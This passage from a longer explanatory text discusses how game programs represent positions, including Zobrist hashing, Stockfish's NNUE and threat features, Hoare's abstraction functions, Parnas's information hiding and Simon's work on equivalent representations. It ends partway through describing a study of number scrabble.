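Chess players can reach the same position by different routes, for example by bringing out White's two knights in either order. A program that looks several moves ahead encounters the same positions repeatedly, and it saves time if it can recognise them and reuse its earlier analysis. A single number that identifies the whole position is quicker to compare than a set of bitboards, and it can also determine where in memory to look for that analysis. Around 1970, Albert Zobrist, at the University of Wisconsin, described a way to compute such a number.

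The program first generates a random 64-bit number for each kind of piece on each square. There are twelve kinds, counting colours, so this takes 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. It generates another for Black to move, and usually four for the castling rights and eight for the file of a possible en passant capture, making 781 in all. The position's hash key is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the numbers that apply to it. The XOR of two binary numbers has a 1 wherever exactly one of them does.

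XORing with the same number twice has no effect, so the program can remove a piece from the key by XORing its number in again. Here is White's knight moving from g1 to f3, with invented 8-bit numbers to keep the example short:

```
key before the move       11001010
white knight on g1        10110100
XOR                       01111110
white knight on f3        01101001
XOR                       00010111
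Black to move             00011110
key after the move        00001001
```

A capture takes one more XOR to remove the captured piece. The program takes the move back by XORing the same numbers into the key again. The order of the XORs doesn't affect the result, so two sequences of moves that reach the same position give the same key.

On the 64-cell board, a knight's jump of two ranks up and one file left always adds 15 to its cell number. In the hash key, the jump from g1 to f3 flips the bits marked 1 in the pattern 11011101, while the same jump from b1 to a3 flips the bits in an unrelated pattern. The program can't tell which squares are neighbours by subtracting or comparing keys, and it can't use the key to generate moves or find the king.

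A 64-bit hash key doesn't contain enough information to recover the position. There are 2^64 possible keys, or about 1.8 × 10^19, while Shannon estimated the number of possible chess positions at roughly 10^43, so on average more than 10^23 positions share each key. Someone with the table of random numbers could work out sets of pieces that produce a given key, but couldn't tell from the key which set had been on the board.

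Many engines save memory by storing only the key with each saved analysis, not the position, and accept the small risk of confusing two positions that share a key. An engine can also keep the keys from earlier in the game to detect repetition. Go programs use them to enforce rules against repeating an earlier whole-board position.

### Features relative to a king

A chess engine also has to judge how good a position is, and many now do this with a small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an article on its history, Yu Nasu introduced the method in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda built it into a version of Stockfish in 2019.

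The input to the network is a long list of features, each of which is either present or absent. The main set in Stockfish, HalfKAv2_hm, has features such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". The engine makes one list from White's point of view and another from Black's. Stockfish's source code from 2022 numbers each feature in this way:

feature = square + 64 × kind of piece + 704 × king's place

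The kinds of piece are numbered from 0 to 10: own pawn, enemy pawn, own knight, enemy knight, and so on, with 10 for both kings. The two kings can share a number because the position of the player's own king is already recorded. Eleven kinds on 64 squares make 704 combinations.

Before using the formula, the engine turns the board to a standard orientation. For Black's list, it XORs every square's index with 56 (111000 in binary). This flips the three bits that encode the rank, so rank 8 becomes rank 1. If the player's king is on files a to d, the engine also XORs every index with 7 (000111), which mirrors the board left to right. The king therefore always ends up on one of the 32 squares on files e to h, which are numbered from 0 to 31. The number for g1 is 29.

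| Whose list | Own king | Piece | Square after turning the board | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | g1 | own knight on f3 | f3 (21) | 20,565 |
| White | b1 | own knight on c3 | f3 (21) | 20,565 |
| Black | g8 | own knight on f6 | f3 (21) | 20,565 |
| Black | g8 | enemy knight on f3 | f6 (45) | 20,653 |

The calculation for the top row is 21 + 64 × 2 + 704 × 29 = 20,565. The same knight on f3 has a different number in each player's list, and knights on three different squares can share one number. According to a comment in the code, the board is rotated 180 degrees for Black, but Stockfish's formula flips only the ranks unless the king's file also requires a left-right mirror.

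This reuse resembles Samuel's treatment of his saved positions. An engine programmer on Chess Stack Exchange wrote that sharing features between the two colours in effect "halves" the number of weights to train, which is "akin to having more data". Mirroring the board from left to right halves the number again. The Chessprogramming wiki gives 45,056 features per side for Stockfish 14, and the mirrored version has 22,528. Chess is not perfectly symmetrical from left to right, though, because kingside and queenside castling differ, and these features leave out castling rights.

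At most 32 of these features are present at once, one for each piece on the board. Each feature has its own column of trained weights, and the network's first layer adds up the columns of the features present. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts one column from each player's total and adds another. Zobrist keys are updated the same way, except that they use XOR instead of ordinary addition and random numbers instead of trained ones.

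A king move takes more computation because the king's square is part of every feature in that player's list, so the engine has to add up the whole list again. The programmers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026) confirms that any king move requires this.

### Adding the attacks to the input

In November 2025 Stockfish's developers added a second kind of feature, which they call threat inputs, alongside HalfKAv2_hm. Their note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), describes each new feature as a pair of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. The developers credit earlier work on the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess.

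A chess player could work out the threats from the squares of the pieces, but the network's first layer can't. It only adds up columns, and a sum of separate piece features can't express that a rook attacks a queen only if the squares between them are empty. The later layers would have to work this out, and they are small because the engine evaluates so many positions. Ordinary code therefore finds the attacks and passes them to the network as threat inputs.

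In one test on ARM processors, the developers estimated that the new version was 13.9 Elo points stronger, give or take 1.9. Elo is the rating scale used for chess players, and a 14-point lead corresponds to scoring about 52% against the weaker side. The drawback is that a single move can change many threats, for example when a bishop moves and opens a line for a rook. According to the release notes for PlentyChess 8.0.0, posted in TalkChess' *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, "many speedups" made the new kind of network viable.

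Stockfish 18 was the first release with threat inputs, and the developers have revised the list several times since:

- In February 2026 they removed the features for attacks on a king. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) puts the saving at 13 megabytes and about 0.8 feature updates each time the engine updates its totals. The smaller network passed their tests for loss of strength.
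- In April they added features for a pawn blocked by another pawn. As Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) explains, they reused the numbering for threats by treating the square in front of a pawn as one that it threatens, but only if another pawn is there. A pawn can't capture straight ahead, so a "threat" in the code is no longer always an attack on the board.
- Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, dropped more threat features as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns. It also retired a second, smaller network that earlier versions had used for some positions.

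### Keeping the encodings consistent

Engines usually use more than one of these encodings. Kreuzer's program began with a padded array and gained bitboards later. It uses the bitboards to find which pieces can move and the array to generate the moves. A table converts between the two numberings, and the program updates both encodings after every move. Stockfish has an array of cells, a set of bitboards, a hash key and the totals for its network. If an engine changes one of its encodings without updating the others, they no longer describe the same position.

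Programmers can check for this by computing an encoding from scratch and comparing it with the updated version, but a fault that appears only after an unusual move is easy to miss. Stockfish had one for nearly five months. When a pawn reached the last rank and became another piece, the engine added and removed threats by a pawn standing on that rank, where no pawn can stay. If the pawn also made a capture on that move, one of these impossible features could remain in the total. The fault dates from the original threat inputs of November 2025, according to the repair note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953* (2026), so Stockfish 18 must have had it too.

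The weights for these impossible features were small random values that remained after training, so the leftover feature changed the network's evaluation slightly. In the longer of two tests, the repaired engine played 101,256 games against the faulty one, winning 25,867 and losing 25,732. The fault had apparently reduced playing strength very little, if at all.

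## What makes a data layout a representation of the task

Stockfish's developers knew what their network's total should have been for the position on the board, so they could call the leftover feature in it a fault. *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) gave the general form of that test. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, wanted a simpler way to prove that programs do what they should. He described the paper as a belated formalisation of other people's ideas.

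### Reading the memory back

A programmer can describe a chess program in terms of positions and moves, or in terms of cells and numbers. Hoare connected the two descriptions with an abstraction function, which takes a state of the memory and returns the position it stands for. The function runs from the memory to the task because several memory states can stand for the same position. On a 0x88 board, for example, 64 of the 128 cells aren't squares, and the position is the same whatever they contain. Hoare's example was a small set of whole numbers, which a program keeps in an array with a count of the cells in use. The arrays [3, 7] and [7, 3] stand for the same set because a set has no order.

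Some memory states don't stand for anything. *Abstraction functions and rep invariants*, a set of University of Washington course notes, describes a program that stores a line as four whole numbers, the coordinates of its two ends. If the ends coincide there is no line, so that case is ruled out by an invariant, a condition that every valid state must meet.

An invariant for a chessboard might require each square's cell to contain a number from −6 to 6 and each side to have exactly one king. If the program also stores the king's square in a separate variable, to avoid searching for it, the invariant must also require the cell for that square to contain the king. A routine that moves the king but doesn't update the variable breaks the invariant. Stockfish's leftover feature broke a similar invariant, which required the total to equal the sum of the columns for the features present.

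Hoare's remaining requirement is about change. Write *A* for the abstraction function and *m* for a valid state of the memory. Then for every such state and every legal move,

*A*(update(*m*)) = move(*A*(*m*))

On the left, the program updates its memory and someone then reads off the position. On the right, someone reads off the position and then makes the move on a real board. The results must agree (mathematicians say that the two routes commute). The update must also leave the memory in a valid state, and when the program answers a question, such as whether d5 is empty, the answer must be right for the position *A*(*m*).

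If the memory represents the correct position at the start of a game, these conditions keep it correct after the first move, then the second, and so on to the end. Similar reasoning supports proofs that a program's users can't detect its encoding. The University of Washington lecture outline *Correctness of data structures* divides the work into three proofs: one each for the abstract operations, the operations on the stored data, and the mapping between them.

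### One rook step

Suppose it is White's turn, with a white rook on d5 and d6 empty. The program uses a 0x88 board with Shannon's piece codes, in which a white rook is 4. Its abstraction function takes each index that passes the 0x88 test, reads the rank from the first four bits and the file from the last four, and puts the piece coded in that cell on the corresponding square.

```
rook on d5     --- one step north --->     rook on d6
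     ^                                          ^
     | A                                        | A
     |                                          |
4 in cell 67   ---    add 16      --->     4 in cell 83
```

To make the move, the program goes along the bottom of the diagram:

1. It adds 16 to 67 and gets 83, which is 0101 0011 in binary.
2. It ANDs 83 with 0x88. The result is zero, so the destination is on the board.
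3. It reads cell 83 and finds 0, so the square is empty.
4. It writes 4 in cell 83 and 0 in cell 67, and changes the side to move to Black.

The first four bits of 83 are 0101, or 5, and the last four are 0011, or 3. Ranks and files are counted from 0, so these mean the sixth rank and the fourth file, or d6. Someone who read the position first and then moved the rook up one square would also put it on d6.

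One example doesn't prove the condition, but the same arithmetic applies to every other square below the eighth rank, because adding 16 always raises the rank by one and leaves the file unchanged. On the eighth rank there is no square to the north, and the 0x88 test stops the program from stepping off the board.

The four steps leave out facts that the board doesn't show, such as castling rights and the count for the 50-move rule. A program that never updated them would have every piece on the right square and still fail Hoare's condition.

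When a rook wraps around from h5 to a6 on a plain 64-cell board, the resulting memory state is still valid. Every cell contains a permitted number, both kings are present, and the position looks like an ordinary one with a rook on a6. The error is only in the step from one state to the next, so no one can detect it from a single snapshot of the memory.

A snapshot doesn't contain the abstraction function either. Most programmers never write the function down, and they don't strictly have to. Clement, of the London firm Adelard, points out that correctness requires only that a suitable function exists, and he explored how to develop a program without defining one. A neural network might therefore satisfy Hoare's condition even though nobody has stated how to read its activations.

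### Keeping the choice in one place

Hoare's condition allows a programmer to replace one encoding with another, but the rest of the program may depend on the old one. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way to limit how much of the program must change. He compared two designs for a program that produces a kind of index. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until the original order returns, and lists all the results alphabetically. From "rook takes pawn" it would also produce "takes pawn rook" and "pawn rook takes".

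One design follows a flowchart. Separate parts of the program, or modules, read, rotate, sort and print the lines, and they all use the same tables in memory, with characters packed four to a machine word. In the other design, one module stores the lines, and only that module's code depends on the storage format. The other modules call a function, CHAR(r,w,c), to get a character by its line, word and position in the word.

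If the programmer later decides to give each character its own machine word, every module in the flowchart design has to change, but only the storage module has to change in the other design. Under the principle Parnas called information hiding, each module should contain a decision that is likely to change, and should reveal as little of it as possible. His own design revealed too much, which he classed as a design error. It specified the order of the rotated lines, which ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

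The evidence in Parnas's paper is modest. Students had built the program successfully in a class project, and Parnas admitted that his view of which design was easier to understand was a "subjective judgment". But Ed Gilbert's experience with Kingsrow fits Parnas's argument, because so much of the code already depended on the old square numbering. GNU Go's programmers hid a little more of the numbering, so code that uses NORTH(EAST(*pos*)) would still work if someone renumbered the points and changed the macros to match.

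Hiding a data layout inside a module can slow a program down, because the program calls a function where it could have read a cell directly. Parnas suggested a tool that would insert the function's instructions at the place of the call, as compilers now do routinely. The machine code may then show no boundary between the modules. Parnas noted that his two designs could produce identical running programs and differ only in the descriptions that people use to understand and change them. Someone who had only the running program then couldn't tell which design its programmers had followed.

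### Structure in the wires or in the code

A layout can satisfy Hoare's condition without resembling a chessboard. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, did resemble one. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, its move generator had 64 similar circuits, one for each square, and wires carried signals between neighbouring squares.

To look for a capture, the chess machine Belle had each piece of the side to move send signals in the directions in which it could attack. Empty squares passed on the signals of rooks, bishops and queens. Another circuit picked the most valuable enemy piece that any signal reached. That piece's square then sent signals back along every kind of move, and the machine picked the least valuable piece that could make the capture. All 64 squares worked at once. Belle began as ordinary software that examined about 200 positions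 a second, and the final machine examined about 160,000.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same basic method on 480 chips. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, calls the 8 × 8 array on each one "effectively a silicon chessboard" in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). Each cell has a four-bit register for the piece on its square. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one chip did for a single position.

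On such a board a rook can't wrap around from h5 to a6, because no wire connects those two squares. Knight moves have their own wires, which link squares that don't touch. An engineer could place all 64 cells in a line, and the chip would find the same moves as long as every wire still joined the same two cells and the signals had time to arrive.

In a 0x88 program, cells 67 and 83 represent neighbouring squares because the code adds 16 to get from one to the other. Nothing in memory connects them. Other code could treat the same 128 bytes, unchanged, as a line of text.

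Matrices, the tables of numbers used throughout scientific computing, depend on the code in the same way. The language C stores them by rows and Fortran by columns:

```
matrix          1  2  3
                4  5  6

by rows         1  2  3  4  5  6
by columns      1  4  2  5  3  6
```

Either order works if every routine uses it. If a routine that reads by column receives the numbers in row order, it treats 1 and 2 as the first column, 3 and 4 as the second, and 5 and 6 as the third. The matrix then has 1, 3, 5 in its top row and 2, 4, 6 below. All six numbers are still there, but four are in the wrong places. With a square matrix, the same mistake swaps rows and columns. If the matrix is also symmetric, so that the number in row 2, column 5 equals the one in row 5, column 2, the mistake has no effect, and the matrix doesn't show which order was used.

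### One word read in two ways

A program can also apply two abstraction functions to the same bits. A famous example is the fast inverse square root in *Quake III Arena*, a video game from 1999. Games often need 1/√*x*, for example to scale an arrow to length 1 when calculating how light falls on a surface. Square roots and divisions were slow, so the game used a subtraction, a shift and a few multiplications.

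Computers usually store numbers with fractional parts in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. A positive number has the form

*x* = 2^*e* × (1 + *f*)

with a whole-number exponent *e* and a fraction *f* between 0 and 1. In the 32-bit format, eight bits hold *e* + 127 and the 23 bits after them hold *f* × 2^23. If a program reads the same bits as one whole number, it gets

*I* = 2^23 × (*e* + 127 + *f*)

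The base-2 logarithm of *x* is *e* + log₂(1 + *f*), and log₂(1 + *f*) is never more than about 0.09 away from *f*. So apart from a fixed multiplier and a fixed shift, the whole number is nearly the logarithm of *x*. The logarithm of 1/√*x* is minus half the logarithm of *x*. The game can therefore halve the whole number, subtract it from a suitable constant and read the result as floating point again. Here is the calculation for *x* = 4:

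```
4 in floating point, read as a whole number    1,082,130,432
half of that                                     541,065,216
1,597,463,007 minus the half                   1,056,397,791
the result, read as floating point                   0.4831
```

The exact answer is 0.5. The game then improves its estimate *y* by computing *y* × (1.5 − 0.5 × *x* × *y*²), which gives 0.4992.

Only the instruction that uses the 32 bits determines whether they are read as a floating-point number or a whole number, and this program switches from one reading to the other and back. Hoare's condition holds only approximately here, because halving the whole number and reading the result as a floating-point number gives nearly what arithmetic on the original number would give.

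### Structure thrown away

Some layouts drop relations that matter to the task. A hash table is a store in which a program looks up an item by a key, such as a name or a number, and it works by turning the key into a place in memory. Suppose the table has 11 slots, numbered from 0 to 10, and the rule is to multiply the key by 7, divide by 11 and take the remainder. Key 20 gives 140, which leaves 8. Key 21 gives 147, which leaves 4. Key 31 gives 217, which also leaves 8, so if 20 is already there the program puts 31 in the next free slot:

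```
slot    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
key     .   .   .   .   21  .   .   .   20  31  .
```

To find 31, the program starts at slot 8, which holds a different key, and moves on to slot 9. To look for 42, whose remainder is also 8, it tries slots 8 and 9 and stops at slot 10, because an empty slot means that the key isn't in the table. If the slots are mostly empty, a search takes only a few steps however many items there are.

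The abstraction function for this table collects the keys, with whatever the program stored beside them, and ignores which slots they occupy. If the program had inserted 31 before 20, the two keys would be in each other's slots, but the table would still represent the same collection. The invariant is that no slot is empty between the one where a search for a key begins and the one that holds the key. If the program deleted 20 by clearing slot 8, a later search for 31 would stop there and fail, even though 31 would still be in slot 9.

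Keys 20 and 21 are consecutive numbers, but they are four slots apart, and 20 is next to 31. The layout doesn't preserve the order of the keys, but a program can recover it by sorting, because the table still contains the keys.

Chess programs often don't store enough information to recover a position. Belle's table had 131,072 entries of eight bytes each. The machine computed a 48-bit hash key for a position and used 16 of the bits, together with the side to move, to choose the entry. It stored the other 32 bits in the entry to distinguish positions assigned to the same one. The entry didn't contain the position itself, so sorting or searching the table couldn't recover it.

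A program can update a position's hash key after each move and get exactly the key it would get by hashing the new position from scratch. The function from positions to keys therefore commutes with the moves. Hoare's condition requires a function in the other direction, from keys to positions. No such function exists because many positions share each key, so the key alone doesn't represent the position in Hoare's sense.

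For each type of piece, Deep Blue's chips had a register that stored the XOR of the locations of all the pieces of that type. If only one was left, the register contained its square, but if there were two, their locations were mixed together. With squares numbered from 0 to 63, knights on c3 (18) and f3 (21) give 7, and so do knights on a1 (0) and h1 (7). A single knight on h1 also gives 7. Whether the 7 represented a square therefore depended on the number of knights, which was stored in another register.

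The information a data layout discards can limit what the program can detect. For each of the last 32 positions, Deep Blue's chips counted the pieces that were now on different squares. A count of zero meant that the position had repeated, and a count of one meant that a single move might repeat it. Hsu wrote that normal software, which usually looked for repetitions in a hash table, couldn't detect that a repetition might be one move away. Stockfish now does this by XORing the current position's key with an earlier one, which cancels the random numbers of every piece that hasn't moved, and looking up the result in a table of single moves. It needs the table because the keys alone don't show that two positions are close.

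### Explicit and implicit information

An array that records a chess position determines whether White is in check, but no cell in it stores the answer. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) reviews several accounts of when a system contains information explicitly, including a 1990 analysis by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh. Words on a page seem explicit for four reasons: they have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, their meaning is determinate, and a reader who knows the language understands them immediately. Kirsh doubted that these properties carry over directly to representations in the mind, and he gave most weight to the last. Explicitness, he wrote, "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". It is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the machine that uses the information.

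In these terms, a 64-cell array makes the piece on d5 more explicit than the locations of the white knights, while bitboards do the reverse. Stockfish's threat inputs give the network's first layer explicit information that was previously implicit in the placement of the pieces. An engine can find a rook's attacks in a few steps from a table indexed by magic multiplication, so by Kirsh's measure the attacks are close to explicit, even though the table looks jumbled to a person.

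Steiner thinks that accounts based on ease of access confuse how a system stores information with how well it can use it, and fail to separate information the system could use from information it is using. He proposes that a system represents something explicitly at a given time if a distinct physical structure then has the function of carrying it. The structure can share some of its parts with others, but if the same units carry two contents at once and nothing separates them, neither content is explicit. On this view, a network's weights hold none of their contents explicitly, because the contents are superimposed. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position that keeps a requirement about structure but allows degrees of explicitness.

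For studying encodings, Kirsh's measure is more useful for judging what a program can do quickly, and Steiner's standard is more useful for judging whether someone who inspects the program will find a separate part that carries the information.

### The program that wanted its queen out

A program can behave as if it follows a rule that is not represented anywhere in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess-program designer who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early".

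Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked where the information might be. Robert Cummins, also a philosopher, began by setting aside a dull possibility. The program might have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, and so construct the goal of moving the queen during the game. The goal would then be in memory after all, though nobody had written it in the code. He described several less obvious cases:

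- **The order of the steps.** The program considers its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. It therefore reaches the queen too soon. By the time it does, it has in effect assumed that every other move is too timid, but it has recorded no such judgement.
- **The opponents.** The program uses weak tactics to fight for the centre. Good players answer them in similar ways, and in the positions that follow, only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right", which lead to his house only in the right town. The directions don't contain the address.
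- **An instruction.** The code does say to move the queen early, but the program only carries out the instruction. It has no stored statement that it could use in reasoning or revise in the light of results. Cummins says that the programmer believed the queen should come out early, and that the program has this belief no more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when someone pulls it.

The instruction departs from Dennett's story because a line of code now mentions the queen. Cummins included it to distinguish a rule that a system represents from one that it executes. In all these cases the program brings its queen out early, but its working memory contains no plan about the queen. If the opponents' replies are part of the cause, someone with a complete copy of the program could find the habit only by running it against good players or working out what they would do.

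### When any mapping is allowed

Hoare's condition requires a function from the memory to the task, and every example so far has had a sensible one. Philosophers have asked what happens if people may choose any function they like. Hilary Putnam raised the problem in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, and John Searle raised it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, published in 1990. In Searle's illustration, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in how its molecules move has the same structure as the program.

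The argument goes like this:

1. A physical object carries out a computation if there is a mapping from its physical states to the states of the computation, and its physical changes match the steps of the computation under that mapping. Schweizer attributes this account to Putnam, and *Computation in Context* (2024) calls it the simple mapping account.
2. The mapping may group physical states in any way, however unnatural.
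3. An ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because heat, light and other influences keep changing it.
4. So for any finite run of a computation, someone can divide a stretch of time into as many intervals as the run has states, and assign the rock's states in each interval to the corresponding state of the run.
5. The rock then goes through the whole run in the right order, so by the first premise it has carried out the computation.

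Belle beat the program Chaos in the play-off for the 1980 world computer championship. The game ended with White's 41st move, so it had 82 positions, including the starting one. Someone could write a table that matches these positions, in order, to the states of a rock at 82 successive moments, and by that table the rock played the game.

Few people accept the conclusion. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve authors who have replied, generally by adding conditions to the mapping. Jack Copeland's reply, which Scheutz (1998) discusses, requires a "standard" interpretation of the terms that describe the machine. Schweizer instead argues that the theory of mind the objection threatens is one nobody should accept anyway. For chess programs, though, the usual reply is enough to distinguish Belle from the rock, and it has three parts.

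The mapping has to be fixed in advance. The rule for reading a 0x88 board was complete before anyone used it for a particular game. The rock's table could only be written after the game, because every entry comes from the record of the moves. A reader therefore learns about the game entirely from the table, and the rock adds no information.

It also has to hold for inputs that did not occur. If Chaos had played a different twelfth move, Belle's registers would have held different values, and the same rule would still have given the correct position. The rock would have behaved exactly as before, so the table would have been wrong. Hoare's condition includes this requirement because it covers every valid state and every legal move, of which a single game tests only a few.

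Finally, the mapping has to be simple. The rule for the 0x88 board takes a few lines and covers every arrangement of pieces, while the rock's table needs a new entry for every moment. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, an online essay, makes the related argument that such examples fail on grounds of computational complexity. If working out the mapping takes as much computation as doing the task, the object has contributed nothing.

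There is no agreed standard for how simple the mapping must be, and researchers who place no limits on their mappings run into the same problem with neural networks. Chess databases show why a standard is hard to set. Many of them store a game as a list of its moves. To record a new move, the program adds it to the end of the list, and the abstraction function plays through the whole list from the starting position. This rule is fixed in advance, works for every possible game and can be stated in a sentence. It meets Hoare's condition exactly. But the list doesn't record which piece is on d5, and the program that stores it doesn't need the rules for how a knight or any other piece moves, because those rules are all in the abstraction function.

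## Representations with the same information and different costs

An array of 64 cells holds no more information about a chess position than a list of the game's moves, but it lets a program look up what stands on d5 without replaying the game. The effect is easiest to see in a small game devised by the AI researcher and psychologist Herbert Simon. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces the game to a book Simon published in 1969.

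### Number scrabble

The numbers 1 to 9 lie face up on nine cards. Two players take turns claiming a card, and the first to hold three that add up to exactly 15 wins. Suppose Ann starts against Ben:

1. Ann takes 2, and Ben takes 9.
2. Ann takes 5. She now needs 8, so Ben takes it.
3. Ann takes 6. With 2 and 6 she needs 7, and with 5 and 6 she needs 4.
4. Ben can stop only one of these. He takes 7, and Ann takes 4 and wins with 4 + 5 + 6.

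Ben lost the game with his first move, but it's hard to see why from the numbers. It is much easier if the cards lie in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Only eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and the square has eight lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The lines are therefore exactly the winning sets. Claiming a number amounts to marking a cell, and the game is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), move for move. With X for Ann and O for Ben, their game ended like this:

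```
X  O  X
O  X  .
X  .  O
```

Ann opened in a corner and Ben answered on a side, when only the centre would have prevented a loss. She then took 6, which gave her two open lines at once. The correspondence between numbers and cells meets Hoare's condition, because claiming a number and then finding it on the square gives the same position as marking that cell directly.

### Two kinds of equivalence

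Larkin and Simon (1987) defined two ways in which representations can be equivalent in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and vice versa. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that follows easily and quickly from what one gives explicitly also follows easily and quickly from the other. Larkin and Simon admitted that "easily" and "quickly" aren't precise, because both depend on which operations are available and how fast they are.

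The row of cards and the magic square are informationally equivalent, because a player who knows the rules can construct either from the other, but for most people they are not computationally equivalent. A player who wants to know which number offers the most ways to win can count the lines on the square: four through the centre, three through each corner and two through the middle of each side. With only the row of cards, the player has to work through the sums and remember the results.

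The numbers can be the better choice for a computer, because the arithmetic that slows people down can save a program a search. Suppose a program playing noughts and crosses already has two marks. It could search the eight lines for one that contains both. But if it numbers the cells as in the magic square, it can subtract the two cells' numbers from 15 to find the only cell that could complete a line, so 2 and 5 give 8. If the two cells don't share a line, the result is either outside the range 1 to 9 or a repeat of one of the two numbers. For example, 9 and 7 give −1, and 9 and 3 give 3.

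Larkin and Simon's example is a physics problem with two weights and three pulleys. One rope runs over pulley A and joins the weights. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C helps hold up the second weight. The problem is to find how heavy the second weight must be for everything to balance if the first weight is 1.

The rope over A has a tension of 1 on each side, so the rope that holds A carries 2. That rope pulls up on both sides of C, which therefore supports 4. The first rope supports another 1, so the second weight is 5.

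Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 facts and counted how many entries a program would check if it searched the list in order. The solution took seven steps and 138 checks. The first step used only four facts but needed all 25 checks, because its rule applies only if no other rope holds the weight, which the program could confirm only by reading the whole list.

They then stored the same facts by location, as in a drawing, with each object linked to whatever it touched. After dealing with a rope, the program could go straight to the pulley at its end, and it never had more than two places to try next. Both versions used the same laws of physics, and almost all of the reduction in work came from the search. The figure of 138 comes from a model, however, not from observing people, and a program with an index to the list would need fewer checks.

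### What the definitions leave out

Waszek illustrates Simon's approach with an imaginary university that keeps its student files on shelves, in order of student number. The archivists can find a file by number in about the same time however many students there are. To find a file by name, they must check the files one by one, so the time grows in proportion to the number of students. New managers want the files in alphabetical order. The archivists leave the shelves as they are and write an alphabetical index that gives each student's number. The managers can now request files by name and get them quickly, without knowing that the shelves are still in number order.

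Waszek argues that Simon's account amounts to defining a representation by the operations it makes fast. By that definition, the university now has an alphabetical archive, even though the shelves are still in numerical order. The definition is close to the work of Hoare and Parnas on hiding a data layout behind a fixed set of operations. Parnas was Simon's colleague at Carnegie Mellon.

Waszek accepts this way of ignoring physical form for mental representations, which psychologists study largely through response times, but objects to it for diagrams on paper. Larkin and Simon's "diagram" was a set of linked records that modelled only one use of the drawing, moving from an object to its neighbours. A table could serve the same purpose. Someone with the actual drawing could also notice a symmetry or find the lowest weight. By Simon's definition, a novice and an expert who look at the same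 drawing may even have different representations, because they can do different things with it quickly. Waszek concludes that Simon's method compares representations only together with a particular way of using them.

Physical form can also enforce some of a task's rules. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, discuss the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks of different sizes between three poles. The pole prevents players from moving a disk from the middle of a stack, so they don't have to remember a rule against it. In a version with cups of coffee, breaking another of the rules would spill the coffee, which gives players a good reason to obey it. The wiring of the chess machine Belle ruled out wraparound in a similar way to the poles.

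Waszek's objection is easier to answer for chess programs than for drawings, because an engineer can list the operations a program uses and time them on a given processor. But the timings apply only to that program's use of those operations on that processor, as the programmers found when they argued over whether 0x88 or a border of sentinels was faster.

### Finding a better representation

Simon's players could avoid a lot of arithmetic by thinking of the magic square. In AI, the idea that changing the representation is part of solving a problem goes back to Saul Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968). Amarel reformulated a well-known puzzle five times, making it easier to solve each time. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank,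 they eat the missionaries there.

Amarel began by naming every person and recording where each one was. Each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2^7 = 128 arrangements. But the rules depend only on how many people of each kind are on each bank, so he replaced the names with three numbers: the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there, and 1 if the boat is there or 0 if it isn't. The puzzle starts at (3, 3, 1) and ends at (0, 0, 0), and these numbers have only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations.

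The two versions are not informationally equivalent, because nobody can recover the names from the numbers. The names never affect which crossings are allowed, though, so a solution in numbers works whichever missionary gets into the boat.

A later change used a symmetry. Running a solution backwards and swapping the banks gives another solution. The state (3, 1, 1), for example, becomes (0, 2, 0). A program can therefore search forwards until it can connect its path to the path's mirror image, which halves the depth of the search. The shortest solutions take 11 crossings. People often get stuck at the sixth, when a missionary and a cannibal have to return together, because it looks like a step in the wrong direction. The only other safe crossing at that point would undo the fifth.

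Amarel made these changes himself. He thought a computer could already make some of them, such as replacing the names with numbers, but that discovering useful features of a problem was harder to automate.

People don't easily find a better representation either. Dou, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing different levels of interaction constraints for deriving visual problem isomorphs*, gave students 20 minutes to work out a strategy for number scrabble. They analysed the results of 100 students, 20 in each of five groups. One group had to work in their heads, one got pen and paper, one got several sets of number cards, and one got a single set. The fifth group also got a single set, but had to keep the cards inside a square frame just big enough for a 3 × 3 grid.

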